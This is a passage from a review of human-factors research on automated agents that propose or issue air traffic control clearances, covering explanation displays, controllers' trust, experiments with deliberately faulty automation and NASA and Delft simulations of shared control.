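The researchers chose the display elements after talking with controllers. When the controller selected a flight, both agents circled the relevant aircraft and listed recent clearances in a corner of the screen. Falcon also drew its complete plans for the selected flight and the other aircraft it had considered. Controllers first asked themselves whether the agent had picked the right aircraft, then whether its clearances made sense given those aircraft.

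The circles revealed the excessive caution described earlier, in which Hawk treated an aircraft catching up at only 12 knots as a problem. They were less useful for flight AKK8. Hawk had taken the flight off its route and was still steering it by headings when the controllers thought it could have resumed its own navigation. The controllers said they didn't understand why and called this "over controlling".

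Hawk works out only its next clearance, so it had no planned return to display. The controllers could see that AKK8 was still on a heading, but not whether Hawk would release it in a minute, was waiting for something, or had no rule for releasing it. If an agent displayed its full plan, controllers could tell whether a return was late or missing from the plan. An agent like Hawk could at least show the condition it is waiting for, if it has one.

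A list of past clearances can also make an agent appear to plan more than it does. Procter and colleagues note that controllers can use Hawk's history to judge whether it behaves as though it had a plan. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports that, in the second assessment, the assessor praised Hawk's "forward planning" because it positioned aircraft early. Although that is a fair judgement of the traffic Hawk produced, a controller who infers a complete plan from such behaviour may count on a next step that Hawk hasn't worked out.

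Falcon's display had the opposite problem. Suppose aircraft A conflicts with B, B's way out conflicts with C, and C's with D. If the controller selects A, Hawk circles B. Falcon optimises all four flights together, so it may circle B, C and D, and it then draws four complete plans. The controller has to compare six pairs of tracks to check that these plans fit together. With eight aircraft there would be 28 pairs, each with its own levels and times. This detail helps explain why one controller found Falcon's display "a lot to interpret".

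The controllers may also have struggled because Falcon's plans were unfamiliar. Hawk's rules come from interviews with experts, so its solutions tend to look like ordinary controlling. Falcon looks for highly optimised paths and often departs from the techniques that controllers learn. The sessions changed the agent and the display together, so they can't show whether the extra lines or the unfamiliar plans caused the difficulty. Showing Falcon's traffic both with full plans and with circles only would help to separate the two.

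Several groups of controllers supported marking the relevant aircraft. One of Fennedy and colleagues' interviewees suggested it as the answer to a "Why?" button, and the TAPAS controllers wanted the callsigns of the aircraft in conflict. The main design problem is how to mark aircraft that are only indirectly relevant. If aircraft D matters only because it limits aircraft C, a full circle around D may make the controller look for a nonexistent conflict between A and D. The display could mark B by default and add C and D when the controller asks why the simplest solution wouldn't work.

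Seeing how an agent worked did not necessarily make controllers trust it. The controllers often judged that neither agent controlled traffic well, and one described growing more negative after an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Chen and colleagues would consider a display successful if it led controllers to lose trust in an agent that performed poorly.

### Buttons, previews and time to object

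The interviewees in Fennedy and colleagues' study had been trained by people who explained things by pointing. Instructors paused the simulator or pointed at the radar screen while they talked. In live training, they also wrote notes and sketched the situation for later. One controller said that written instructions would take too long in a fast-changing situation. The controllers' suggestions for software follow the same habits:

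- a "Why?" button that brings up a short text or highlights the relevant traffic on the radar
- a preview of what will happen if the controller accepts the advice
- keywords instead of sentences, such as the two callsigns and their new headings
- a switch to turn explanations on and off
- fuller explanations during radar playback, with a picture of the traffic at the time

One controller preferred a written or visual explanation to a spoken one, which is easy to mishear, especially for someone already listening to pilots.

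An assistant that proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway at Alicante, in Spain, gives control tower staff a more developed version of such a query. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) divides the assistant's information into four levels by how long each should take to absorb. An overview of the traffic should take less than 5 seconds. Hovering over an aircraft shows the main reason for its place in the order, which should take less than 10 seconds to absorb. Clicking on its number shows the data behind a change, which should take less than a minute. A log of all changes, for review after the shift, should take one to five minutes.

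The designers removed some levels after early sessions with controllers, who wanted brief information at busy times and more detail in quiet periods. The times for each level are design targets that nobody had measured when the paper appeared. They need adjusting for en-route work. An aircraft at 480 knots flies 8 nautical miles during a one-minute explanation, so the third level would suit only conflicts that are still a long way off.

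The tower assistant's brief explanation gives the time at which the aircraft should use the runway and, after a change, which aircraft has moved ahead of which. It doesn't include why that order is better than another. The designers considered several versions and chose this one because it was the most concise.

If the agent can start an action by itself, controllers also need time to object. In Veyrié and colleagues' workshops, the prototype assistant gave the controller five seconds to veto a routine task before taking it over. The two experienced controllers in the final workshop called this much too short. They suggested allowing 10 or 15 seconds and letting the controller take a task back until the assistant had started it. They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of changes in the level of automation. Like the TAPAS controllers, they wanted the information on the radar screen, and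 they suggested a small symbol beside anything the assistant had changed.

A 15-second veto period matters little for a routine frequency or code change, but more for a turn to avoid a conflict. In the earlier crossing, with two minutes left before the aircraft would meet, waiting 15 seconds raises the smallest sufficient turn from 25.5° to 29.3°. An agent that resolves conflicts would therefore have to announce its clearances early and include the veto period in its plan. Otherwise, by the time the controller had checked a clearance, the turn might no longer be large enough.

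The workshop participants wanted to understand the labels on the screen, see what the assistant was doing and know how to stop it. They did not ask for richer or more frequent explanations. One said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." Another complained that the assistant's activity wasn't visible at all. A display can meet both demands if it makes the next action obvious and leaves the reasons for later.

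### What controllers say and what they do

Controllers may act differently when handling real or simulated traffic than they predict in interviews. Fennedy and colleagues' interviewees mostly expected to reject advice they disagreed with. In TAPAS, controllers who disagreed with a clearance still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. The two groups used different systems, one of them imaginary, which could also explain the contrast. Still, it is a good reason not to treat controllers' answers about hypothetical conflicts as predictions of what they will do.

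Controllers in several studies said they wanted to preview the effects of a solution before accepting it, but participants in the Delft experiment didn't make full use of the previews they had. People may ask for a feature because it sounds sensible and then rarely find a reason to use it.

These findings also depend on who took part. All eight experienced controllers in Veyrié and colleagues' workshops were instructors, as were three of the eight controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed. Instructors may value explanations more than other controllers do, because explaining is part of their job, or they may be better at working without them. Only three of Fennedy and colleagues' interviewees were qualified in area control, the en-route work that most of the agents discussed here are being designed for. Several of the others worked in approach control, closer to airports, where there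 is usually less time to resolve a conflict.

Interviews and observed trials are good for finding problems that controllers can see and describe, such as a confusing label, a picture that hides an aircraft or a screen in the wrong place. Controllers are much less able to say how often they would catch a plausible mistake, because they don't know about the ones they have missed. Seven of the eight interviewees saw no need for reasons when they agreed with the advice, but that includes cases where they and the system would both be wrong.

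The TAPAS researchers made the prototype malfunction in runs where the agent acted alone, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues say they expected this of well-trained controllers, but their paper doesn't describe how obvious the faults were. The same controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills they used to catch the faults and take over, which the three-day trial was too short to test.

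### From a surprising proposal to a decision

Together, the studies suggest how a query might work in practice. In the crossing example, A and B would meet in five minutes. The agent proposes turning A left by 15° to pass ahead of B. The controller would have turned A right to pass behind B. This time, another aircraft, C, is south of A's route, and a right turn would bring A too close to C.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
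|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the proposal | The display shows "A left 15°", 7.4 miles from B in 5.8 minutes, and the planned return to route | Good for the content: TAPAS controllers chose similar fields after using the prototype |
| 2. Notice the difference | The controller expected a right turn | Interviews: nearly all wanted no reason when the advice matched their view |
| 3. Decide whether to ask | There are five minutes left and nothing else is urgent | Controllers disagree, and none of these studies measured a cut-off |
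| 4. Look for the cause | A circle marks C | Observed: circles helped controllers judge Hawk and Falcon, though they weren't controlling |
| 5. Ask about the alternative | The controller points to a right turn and the display answers "Right 15°: 3 miles from C" | Interviewees proposed similar tools; none of these studies tested one |
| 6. Choose | The controller accepts the left turn, adjusts it or finds another solution | Observed in part: TAPAS controllers accepted workable advice, but nobody measured the effect of an answer |
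| 7. Check and issue | The controller looks at the traffic again before speaking to the pilot | Inference from how fast the traffic moves |
| 8. Keep the record | The system stores the proposal, the question, the answer and the final clearance | Interviews: all eight wanted reasons available for reports |

Many queries could end at the fourth step, because the circle around C may make the reason for avoiding a right turn obvious without any text. The fifth step matters more when no aircraft is in the way of a right turn. The accurate answer might then be "right 15° is also safe", and the controller would then know that the disagreement is a matter of preference.

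The second step depends on the controller having their own idea of what to do, which the display can't supply. Without one, they won't be surprised by a left turn. A controller who has just taken over the sector, or has watched the agent work for an hour, may have no such idea. For that controller, a "Why?" button is a weak safeguard because nothing prompts them to press it.

An answer can look convincing even when it is out of date. The TAPAS agent received new positions and flight plans only every 30 seconds, and an aircraft at 480 knots flies 4 nautical miles in that time. An answer based on old positions could describe a gap that has already closed. The display should update the answer while the controller has it open, or mark it as out of date.

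An experimenter could test the fifth step by letting controllers point to their own solution in only some runs, with C in the way half the time. The answer would be worth the time it takes if it stopped controllers from turning A towards C without discouraging safe right turns.

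## Experiments with faulty automation

Interviews can't show how often people catch an automated system's mistakes, so researchers build simulated automation that fails on purpose. It may give no warning of a conflict, or propose a solution that leads to another one. Only a few of these experiments used professional controllers. Most of the detailed figures come from students who had learned a simplified version of the job earlier the same day, so the figures are better for comparing displays than for predicting how often a controller would miss a failure.

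### A conflict the aid missed

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation with controllers. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it.

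For that conflict, the controllers would have been better off without the aid. The result shows that experience doesn't protect people from this problem, but one conflict is too few to estimate how often it would happen in a real sector.

Faulty advice on how to solve a conflict did less harm. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017), 24 participants handled medium or heavy traffic with reliable advice, unreliable advice and no advice. The faulty advisories solved the original conflict but created a second one. Advice improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control. In the unreliable runs, participants trusted the advice less but relied on it just as much, and their performance did not decline. The researchers conclude that imperfect advice is useful as long as it is right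 often enough to be better than none.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Trapsilawati and colleagues found that a vertical view of traffic helped both professional controllers and novices, even when the automation's advice was imperfect. A vertical view makes a proposed climb easier to check because it draws the levels of nearby aircraft, which a radar screen shows only as numbers.

A faulty advisory is also easier to notice than a missed conflict. It names an aircraft and appears at a definite moment, so the controller has a reason to look at the right part of the screen. When an aid misses a conflict, nothing appears, and the controller has to find it while assuming that the aid would have found it first.

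### Attention moves to other work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes such misses mainly to where people direct their attention. People neglect an automated task when they are also doing other tasks by hand. The review finds this in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

In an American simulation with professional controllers, the planner looked more at the decision-support tool and less at the radar when automation was added, but looked back towards the radar when traffic increased. A controller who is reading the tool is not building an independent picture of the traffic to check it against.

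People can also look at the right information and still follow wrong advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined why people made this error in a supervisory control task. Some had not checked all the relevant information. Others had seen that it contradicted the advice and discounted it, or had looked at it without taking it in. A display that is quicker to read would help people who skip checks for lack of time, but it would help much less with people who look at the contradiction and still miss it.

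Giving less attention to reliable automation is partly sensible. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 clearances, and checking each clearance takes five seconds. The controller would spend about 83 minutes on checks for every mistake found. Nearly every check would confirm that the agent was right, so most of that time would seem wasted to a controller with other work to do.

After noticing a failure, the controller still has to correct it, which requires knowing which levels are free, which pilots are about to call and what the next sector's controller expects. A controller who has not been following the traffic must work most of this out while the aircraft keep moving, and may create a new conflict while resolving the one the automation missed.

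Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, measured how well participants could judge whether two aircraft would conflict. Those who judged this better later intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, although the skill left much of the difference between people unexplained. This gives some support to controllers' worry that they will supervise automation less well as their skills fade.

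### One failure after a run of successes

The same laboratory, at the University of Western Australia, ran an experiment in which 192 novices worked in simulated air traffic control and the automation failed only once. Some had a tool that highlighted conflicts and near misses, but they had to solve the conflicts themselves. Others had automation that solved conflicts for them, and the rest had both. The table compares how often each group missed the failure.

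| Automation provided | What failed | Misses compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When the highlighting still worked, participants also detected the failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only automatic resolution. But when the highlighting failed, participants did worse than they would have without it, apparently because they had come to assume that unmarked aircraft were safe.

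This is the best evidence so far about circling relevant aircraft, a feature that controllers liked in several studies. The circles help when the agent's plan is wrong but its list of relevant aircraft is right. If the same error produces a bad plan and leaves a relevant aircraft uncircled, the circles make the error harder to find. It would be safer for a second program, which searches for conflicts separately from the agent, to choose which aircraft to circle, especially if it uses different data.

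The smaller differences should be treated with caution because, with 48 people in each group, 8 percentage points is only four people. An experiment with a single failure gets only one answer from each participant, but an experiment with many failures can't replace it, because people who have seen several failures start to look for the next.

### Returning to manual control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) used more frequent failures. The 204 participants, all undergraduates, practised controlling by hand for half an hour, then worked through three half-hour scenarios, usually with about eight aircraft in the sector. The automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly.

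For half the participants, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same level, and the participants had to decide which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the automation solved each conflict by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and the only sign of a failure was that neither aircraft climbed.

The two groups caught a similar share of the failures, but the group with automatic resolution took 12.1 seconds longer to act. In the crossing conflict used earlier, this delay raises the smallest sufficient turn from 25.5° to 28.5° with two minutes left, and from 52.5° to 67.2° with one minute left. The group with highlighting acted faster but had more false alarms, in which participants tried to separate aircraft that would have passed safely.

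Every three minutes, the researchers paused the task and asked participants to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. When a participant's workload rose one point above their own average, their odds of catching the next failure fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally catches 80% of failures would then catch about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.4. These results support the idea that overload can lead to over-trust, but the researchers measured workload and didn't vary it, so something else may have caused both the higher workload and the misses.

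Less expectedly, a one-point rise in a participant's trust multiplied the odds of catching a failure by 1.36. Perhaps participants whose trust rose had learned to predict when the automation would fail. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 102 participants, rising trust had instead made people slower to respond. Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same kind of automation. Researchers can therefore learn little about over-trust from a trust rating unless they also know whether the trust is justified.

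The pauses may have made failures easier to catch. Participants could still see the aircraft on the screen while they answered the questions, and they had no time limit. Controllers handling real traffic do not get pauses in which to study the screen.

### Do failures get worse as automation does more?

Griffiths and colleagues set out to test an influential meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more extensive automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but makes people worse at handling failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They expect people to handle failures worst when the automation chooses or carries out actions rather than only supplying information. An agent that issues its own clearances would do both.

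The 12-second delay fits this account, but the workload results fit it less well. Participants with automatic resolution reported only slightly less work, and the difference was not statistically significant. Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual control only with the most automated aid, but were complacent with all the aids.

Several results point the other way. In the experiment with a single failure, people missed far more conflicts when simple highlighting failed than when automatic resolution did. Trapsilawati and colleagues found no loss of situation awareness with advice on resolving conflicts, although such advice automates more of the task than a conflict alert does. In an older experiment, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. They took longer to notice failures in the controls they were operating by hand than in those the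 autopilot was operating, because flying by hand left them less attention for spotting faults.

The amount of automation may matter less than whether the person's remaining work keeps them looking at the aircraft that need attention. The two Australian experiments used similar highlighting but got different results. In one, the automation failed on a fifth of the conflicts, so participants had good reason to keep searching the unmarked traffic. In the other, it failed only once, and participants had no such reason before then. Nobody has yet varied both the number of failures and the type of automation in a way that would settle this.

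The order of conditions can also make an experiment's results hard to interpret. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a simulation of a busy en-route sector with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at a time. Participants worked for eight minutes with high automation, then eight with ordinary tools and finally eight with malfunctioning automation. Because the malfunctions always came last, any extra strain during them could also come from fatigue.

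### Effects of transparency on errors, acceptance and effort

Making the agent's workings visible might reduce these drawbacks while keeping the benefits of automation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on this, about half of them military. Twelve used people who were not experts in the task, and only two concerned civil aviation.

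Six of the experiments asked people to respond to an agent's proposals, the task closest to a controller judging an advisory. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger experiment that varied both the display and how often the advice was wrong. Its 193 participants, who were students and members of the public, chose between unmanned vehicles for a mission. The table lists the main outcomes separately.

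| Outcome of greater transparency | van de Merwe and colleagues: proposal experiments | Gegoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting wrong advice | Better in three, no effect in one | No protection against over-trust in highly reliable advice |
| Accepting right advice | Better in the same three, no effect in one | Better, especially when the advice was often wrong |
| Time to decide | Shorter in two, longer in one, unchanged in one | Shorter |
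| Workload | No measured change | Lower |

Extra information doesn't always overload people. Workload increased in only two of the 17 experiments. In one, a robot's written messages gave people more to read. In the other, people looked at the display for longer when it had more symbols.

However, participants in most of these experiments had only one agent to judge and knew that judging it was their task. A controller reads the display between radio calls. An increase too small to detect in the laboratory could matter when a dozen aircraft each have an explanation attached.

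The effect of transparency on situation awareness depends partly on how researchers measure it. In one of the proposal experiments, greater transparency improved awareness when researchers stopped the simulation and asked factual questions about it, but not when they asked people to rate their own awareness. Self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge, so a controller's statement that a display is easy to understand should not count as proof that it is.

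Where the information appears also matters. The review includes a series of experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. Marking automatic activity beside the equipment it affected, along with other feedback about individual components, helped operators respond faster and detect more problems. In a later experiment, an agent ran the whole plant, and some operators had separate displays showing what it was doing. They detected fewer problems and checked the plant's condition less often than operators without the displays, possibly because the displays drew their attention away from the plant.

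The automation's design also changed between those experiments, so the separate displays may not be the whole cause. But the finding fits the Spanish controllers' request in TAPAS for conflict information on the radar screen. Simulations often spread information across several screens. Trapsilawati and Chen, in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and SA*, describe a set-up in which controllers had separate screens for the radar, the flight strips, an extra view of the traffic and the advice, and might have to look at all four to check a single proposal.

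### Explanations that persuade without informing

Transparency can increase acceptance of right advice without helping people to recognise wrong advice. Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate these effects, uses the two acceptance rates introduced earlier: a for sound advice and b for faulty advice. A person's ability to tell them apart is:

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose controllers without an explanation accept 80% of sound advisories and 40% of faulty ones. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. With an explanation, they accept 90% of sound advisories and 57% of faulty ones, and d′ is still about 1.1. They accept more sound advisories because the explanation has made them more willing to accept any advisory, not because they are better at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

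If 950 of every 1,000 advisories are sound, that change adds 95 correct acceptances and about 9 dangerous ones. If the explanation had instead reduced acceptance of faulty advice to 20%, d′ would have risen to 2.1, with 10 fewer dangerous acceptances than without an explanation.

Gegoff's experiment shows that a display can contain evidence of an error without ensuring that people use it. Participants worked through 120 missions, with up to a minute for each. The simpler display compared two vehicles and gave the agent's final scores. The more transparent one also showed which hazards the agent had included and how much each had changed the score. The agent sometimes left out a hazard or got its effect wrong, and a careful participant could find the error by comparing the display with the map.

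Among participants whose agent gave correct information 65% of the time, the fuller display stopped them from rejecting good advice too often. Participants whose agent was right 90% of the time still accepted bad advice just as often with the fuller display, most likely because they had stopped checking it against the map. They could notice a hazard missing from the display only by looking for it on the map.

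The 90% condition had at most 12 missions with inaccurate information, and fewer in which the recommended vehicle was also wrong, so there were few chances to see a benefit. Gegoff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate because people became more inclined to agree with the automation. A rise in both acceptance rates would produce this pattern.

Less checking is another warning sign. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed only one experiment in which airline pilots responded to an automated agent's proposals. In it, a planner recommended airports for aircraft that could not land at their destinations, and pilots verified its plans less when it was more transparent. This saved effort if the display had given them what they needed, but left them more exposed to the planner's mistakes if it only looked thorough. Counting checks can't distinguish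 these cases, so an experiment also needs to include plans that are wrong in ways the explanation doesn't reveal.

When the agent's data are wrong, even a faithful explanation can make a dangerous clearance look better. If the agent has recorded aircraft B at flight level 340 when B is at 360, it could clear aircraft A to 360 and truthfully explain that, by its calculations, this keeps A 2,000 feet above B.

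### When the display uses wrong data

Researchers at Delft tested a similar problem with the solution space diagram. Their 16 participants were students and staff who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. The radar showed each aircraft's correct position, while the diagram used the position that the aircraft broadcast. In some runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its true position. The diagram therefore drew that aircraft's wedge in the wrong place and could leave unshaded a heading that would lead to a loss of separation.

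The automation gave four advisories in each run, and the fault made three of them wrong. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one, while traffic ran at three times normal speed. If they did neither, the automation carried out the advisory. Half the participants could click on a wedge to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its wedge. The other half had to match wedges to aircraft by eye.

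In the more complex sector, the linked display helped significantly more people identify the faulty aircraft and say what was wrong with its position. This is good evidence that a display can help people find bad data if it lets them compare two sources.

The better diagnosis did not significantly increase rejections, and participants in both groups accepted many of the faulty advisories. This was partly because the simulator let people control an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory, whether or not they accepted the advisory. Many clicked "accept" simply to take control and then gave the aircraft a different clearance.

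The linked display also took effort to use. In the simpler sector with the fault, participants with this display inspected more diagrams and took longer to respond. Only three discovered the quickest method, clicking first on the wedges near the proposed heading, and two of them rejected most of the faulty advice. Training people to check a plan may therefore matter as much as giving them the means to do so, although two people are too few to establish this.

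### Countermeasures

Some direct evidence supports showing operators the agent's limits. In two experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, operators supervised several unmanned aircraft that reported what they could and could not do. One message read, "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Operators who had this information reported better awareness and lower workload, and some evidence suggested that they began avoiding hazards sooner. The message helped because it told operators which tasks to take over and which to leave to the aircraft. An automated tactical agent could likewise tell the controller that it has no reliable climb rate for an aircraft and can plan only that aircraft's heading.

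Grading alerts by certainty has less support. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes experiments in which student pilots watched for conflicts on a cockpit traffic display while doing a flying task. An alert with three levels of urgency was no better than one with two. The researchers leave open whether showing the likelihood of a conflict would help. For a controller, a predicted separation of "5.2 miles, possibly 4.6" should be more useful than "80% confident", because it shows what could go wrong and can be compared with the separation minimum, though this is still an inference.

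Asking controllers for their own solution before they see the agent's should preserve an independent view of the traffic and stop a fluent explanation from shaping it. The available data test this idea only indirectly. Gegoff and colleagues made participants judge in every mission whether the agent's information was accurate, but participants still over-trusted the 90% reliable agent. Requiring people to check is therefore not enough. Giving a heading or level without thinking would be harder than choosing between "accurate" and "inaccurate".

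Asking controllers questions about the traffic may also help them when automation fails. In a small Delft experiment, eight people monitored fully automated control, and in some runs they answered questions that required a broad understanding of the situation. After those questions, their workload peaked lower when the automation failed, but their control was not necessarily safer or more efficient. The researchers suggest using the questions in training.

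Asking controllers for a full solution to every conflict would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. They could instead be asked for a quick answer, such as which aircraft should move, on a small sample of conflicts that are still several minutes away. The sample would have to include ordinary-looking conflicts. An experiment could then compare how often controllers catch a rare faulty plan with and without these questions.

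Controllers would have less to read if information appeared only when something triggered it. In the simulation described in *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, advice appeared only after the controller had made too many decisions that complicated their own traffic, and this made control more efficient. However, the system gave advice rather than explanations, and because it responded to the controller's poor decisions, it would not have exposed a poor decision by an agent.

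A trigger based on disagreement has a similar gap, because it does not fire when the controller and the agent make the same mistake. Triggers based on the controller's state are not ready either, because the effect of trust changed from one Australian experiment to the next. The agent's safety margins are a more promising basis. When a plan has little margin, the display could show its worst simulated run, as suggested earlier for Mallard, even if the controller saw no reason to ask.

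## Simulations in which the agent issues clearances itself

A controller who is busy or doubtful can stop a clearance the agent has only proposed by doing nothing, but a clearance the agent issues itself goes ahead unless the controller intervenes. To stop a bad one, the controller has to notice it before the agent sends it, interrupt the agent, and take over the aircraft with enough time left to issue a better clearance.

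NASA's Ames Research Center simulated this arrangement between 2007 and 2012, with controllers supervising automation that handled most conflicts in a sector. Delft University of Technology later simulated the shared arrangement, in which each aircraft is assigned to either the controller or the automation. None of the experiments described here deliberately introduced faults in the automation, so they show how controllers work with an agent that mostly works as intended.

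### What NASA's automation solved alone

NASA's work began in August 2007 with a small study that ranged from planning every change by hand to fully automated conflict resolution (Homola, 2008). *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports a much longer test, held over four afternoons in early 2010. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, analyses how the controllers and the automation divided the work.

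Each run lasted three hours and covered eight US sectors, with two to three times normal traffic, storms to avoid and arrival times to meet. Some sectors held more than 60 aircraft at their busiest. The automation sent its clearances by data link directly to the aircraft's flight computers. What the automation did and what the controller saw depended on the time left before the aircraft would lose separation.

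| Time left | What the automation did | What the controller saw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 3 minutes, modest solution | Sent any solution that needed a turn of 60° or less, a level change under 2,200 feet and a speed change of 50 knots or less | A box in the conflict list, cyan while the automation worked and green when it sent the clearance |
| 10 to 3 minutes, larger solution | Left the conflict to the controller | The same box in yellow |
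| Under 3 minutes | Sent an emergency heading to one or both aircraft | Both aircraft in red, with labels showing which would turn, which way and to what heading |

A controller who received a conflict back could ask the automation for a solution and edit it, or draw a new route, which the software checked for conflicts as the controller changed it. But if the conflict was unsolved with three minutes left, the automation's emergency function could still send a heading. The yellow box showed that the conflict had been returned to the controller, but not when the automation would intervene.

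The controllers rated their role highly, at 4.3 out of 5. They said finding the conflicts without the automation would have been almost impossible, so they could hardly have checked it independently. For most aircraft, the display showed only their altitude and whether they were climbing or descending, to keep the screen readable.

Aircraft lost separation 42 times in 96 sector-hours. The automation detected these conflicts with three minutes or less left or, by the researchers' criteria, not at all, so the conflict list gave controllers little or no warning when they most needed it.

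Climbs and descents caused much of the trouble because their paths are harder to predict. From the published counts, about 27% of conflicts involving a climbing or descending aircraft first appeared with less than three minutes left, compared with 7% of those between level aircraft. The automation had cleared these climbs and descents in advance, without involving the controller. Controllers with a low workload most often named climbs and descents as the tasks they would rather do themselves.

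### When both act on the same conflict

The controllers liked the emergency headings much less than the rest of the system, rating them 2.9 out of 5. Their comments describe cases where the controller and the automation were each trying to solve the same conflict. One controller would turn an aircraft left, back towards its route and away from traffic, and the automation would turn it right. Another had stopped an aircraft's descent to keep it safely above crossing traffic, but the automation still turned the crossing aircraft, which left the controller with an aircraft on an unnecessary heading.

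Such turns could also cause further conflicts. An emergency heading took the aircraft off its planned route, and the conflict search covered only five minutes straight ahead. The controller then had to return the aircraft to its route, perhaps while another alert was starting. Controllers with a high workload most often wanted the automation to take over this task.

In 22 of the 42 losses of separation, an emergency heading either caused the loss or failed to prevent it. Homola and colleagues caution that late detection and the controllers' own actions also affected these cases, so the count is not a failure rate for the algorithm. The cases do show that two safeguards can interfere with each other when each operates without the other's plan.

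The controllers also disagreed about blame. Nearly all said that a controller who intervenes should become responsible for the conflict, but in their comments some made exceptions for conflicts that the automation handed back when no resolution was available. One called a handover with a minute or two left "a VERY grey area". The system should therefore display the time of a handover and record it.

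### Stopping a clearance before it goes out

In August 2012, NASA ran another simulation with different timing, described in *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013). Conflicts could appear ten minutes ahead, but the automation could not send a solution until eight minutes were left. Emergency headings could appear at three minutes and be sent at two. Controllers could type "NU", for "no uplinks", to stop the automation from sending conflict solutions to a particular aircraft.

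In the crossing conflict used earlier, these pauses increase the turn needed to keep the two aircraft separated. The aircraft would lose separation about 27 seconds before meeting. Delaying the turn from ten minutes before that loss to eight raises the smallest sufficient turn only from about 5° to 6°, but a delay from three minutes to two raises it from 15° to 21°.

Blocking a clearance also doesn't solve the conflict. Suppose the controller blocks the emergency turn at the last moment, takes 30 seconds to choose another solution, and the pilot takes 30 seconds to act on it. By then, one minute is left before the loss of separation, and the smallest turn that would prevent it is about 36°. A countdown should show the last moment at which blocking the clearance is wise, which comes before the last moment at which it is possible.

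Five controllers each worked one sector through six 40-minute runs, at about twice normal traffic. The automation sent 288 of the 558 conflict clearances without involving the controllers. They blocked it 100 times, usually for both aircraft in a conflict, with each aircraft counted separately. Blocks lasted just under two minutes on average, but some lasted more than six.

The controllers used this power very differently. The controller in sector 38 often acted before the automation had started on a conflict, blocked it more than anyone else and "never" liked its emergency headings. The controller in sector 49 left most of the work to the automation and reported very little time pressure. But even that controller had to watch climbing aircraft and step in before the automation turned them, because stopping the climb was easier.

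These differences may come from the sectors as much as from the controllers. Sector 38 was narrow, and the controller in sector 49 had the most time and space. The controllers didn't swap sectors, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Two losses of separation occurred in the 20 sector-hours of these runs, compared with about nine expected at the 2010 rate. Cabrall and colleagues attribute the two losses to problems with the simulation. The block cannot be credited with the whole improvement, because the 2012 sectors were less crowded, the automation's limits had also changed, and the experiment had no group without the block.

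The block also ended when the aircraft passed to the next controller, so a controller who had blocked the automation to protect a plan that ran past the sector boundary would have had to tell the next controller about it. A visible mark that stays with the aircraft would be safer, though NASA didn't try one.

### Giving each aircraft one owner

Delft's approach gives every aircraft a single owner to avoid such clashes. De Rooij and colleagues first tried it with six controllers from Maastricht, who worked 90 minutes of simulated traffic over the Netherlands and Germany. The controller's aircraft had green labels, and the automation's had blue ones. An arriving aircraft's label was partly coloured to suggest an owner, and the controller could take the aircraft or hand it over at any time by clicking on its callsign.

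The suggestions followed simple rules, which differed between participants. Some allocated aircraft by how much they had to change level, some by which sector they entered, and some gave every aircraft to the same owner. Most controllers ignored the suggestions, and three rejected allocation by sector outright. They preferred to hand over aircraft in steady flight with no conflicts ahead.

On average, the automation was responsible for the aircraft for 78% of the flight time, yet the controllers still issued 51% of the clearances. The automation could change only flight levels, so the controllers often took an aircraft back for less than a minute, sent it on a direct route and returned it. Their workload did not fall as the automation's share rose. The fairly light traffic may have hidden a benefit, but the number of aircraft assigned to the automation is clearly a poor measure of the work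 left for controllers.

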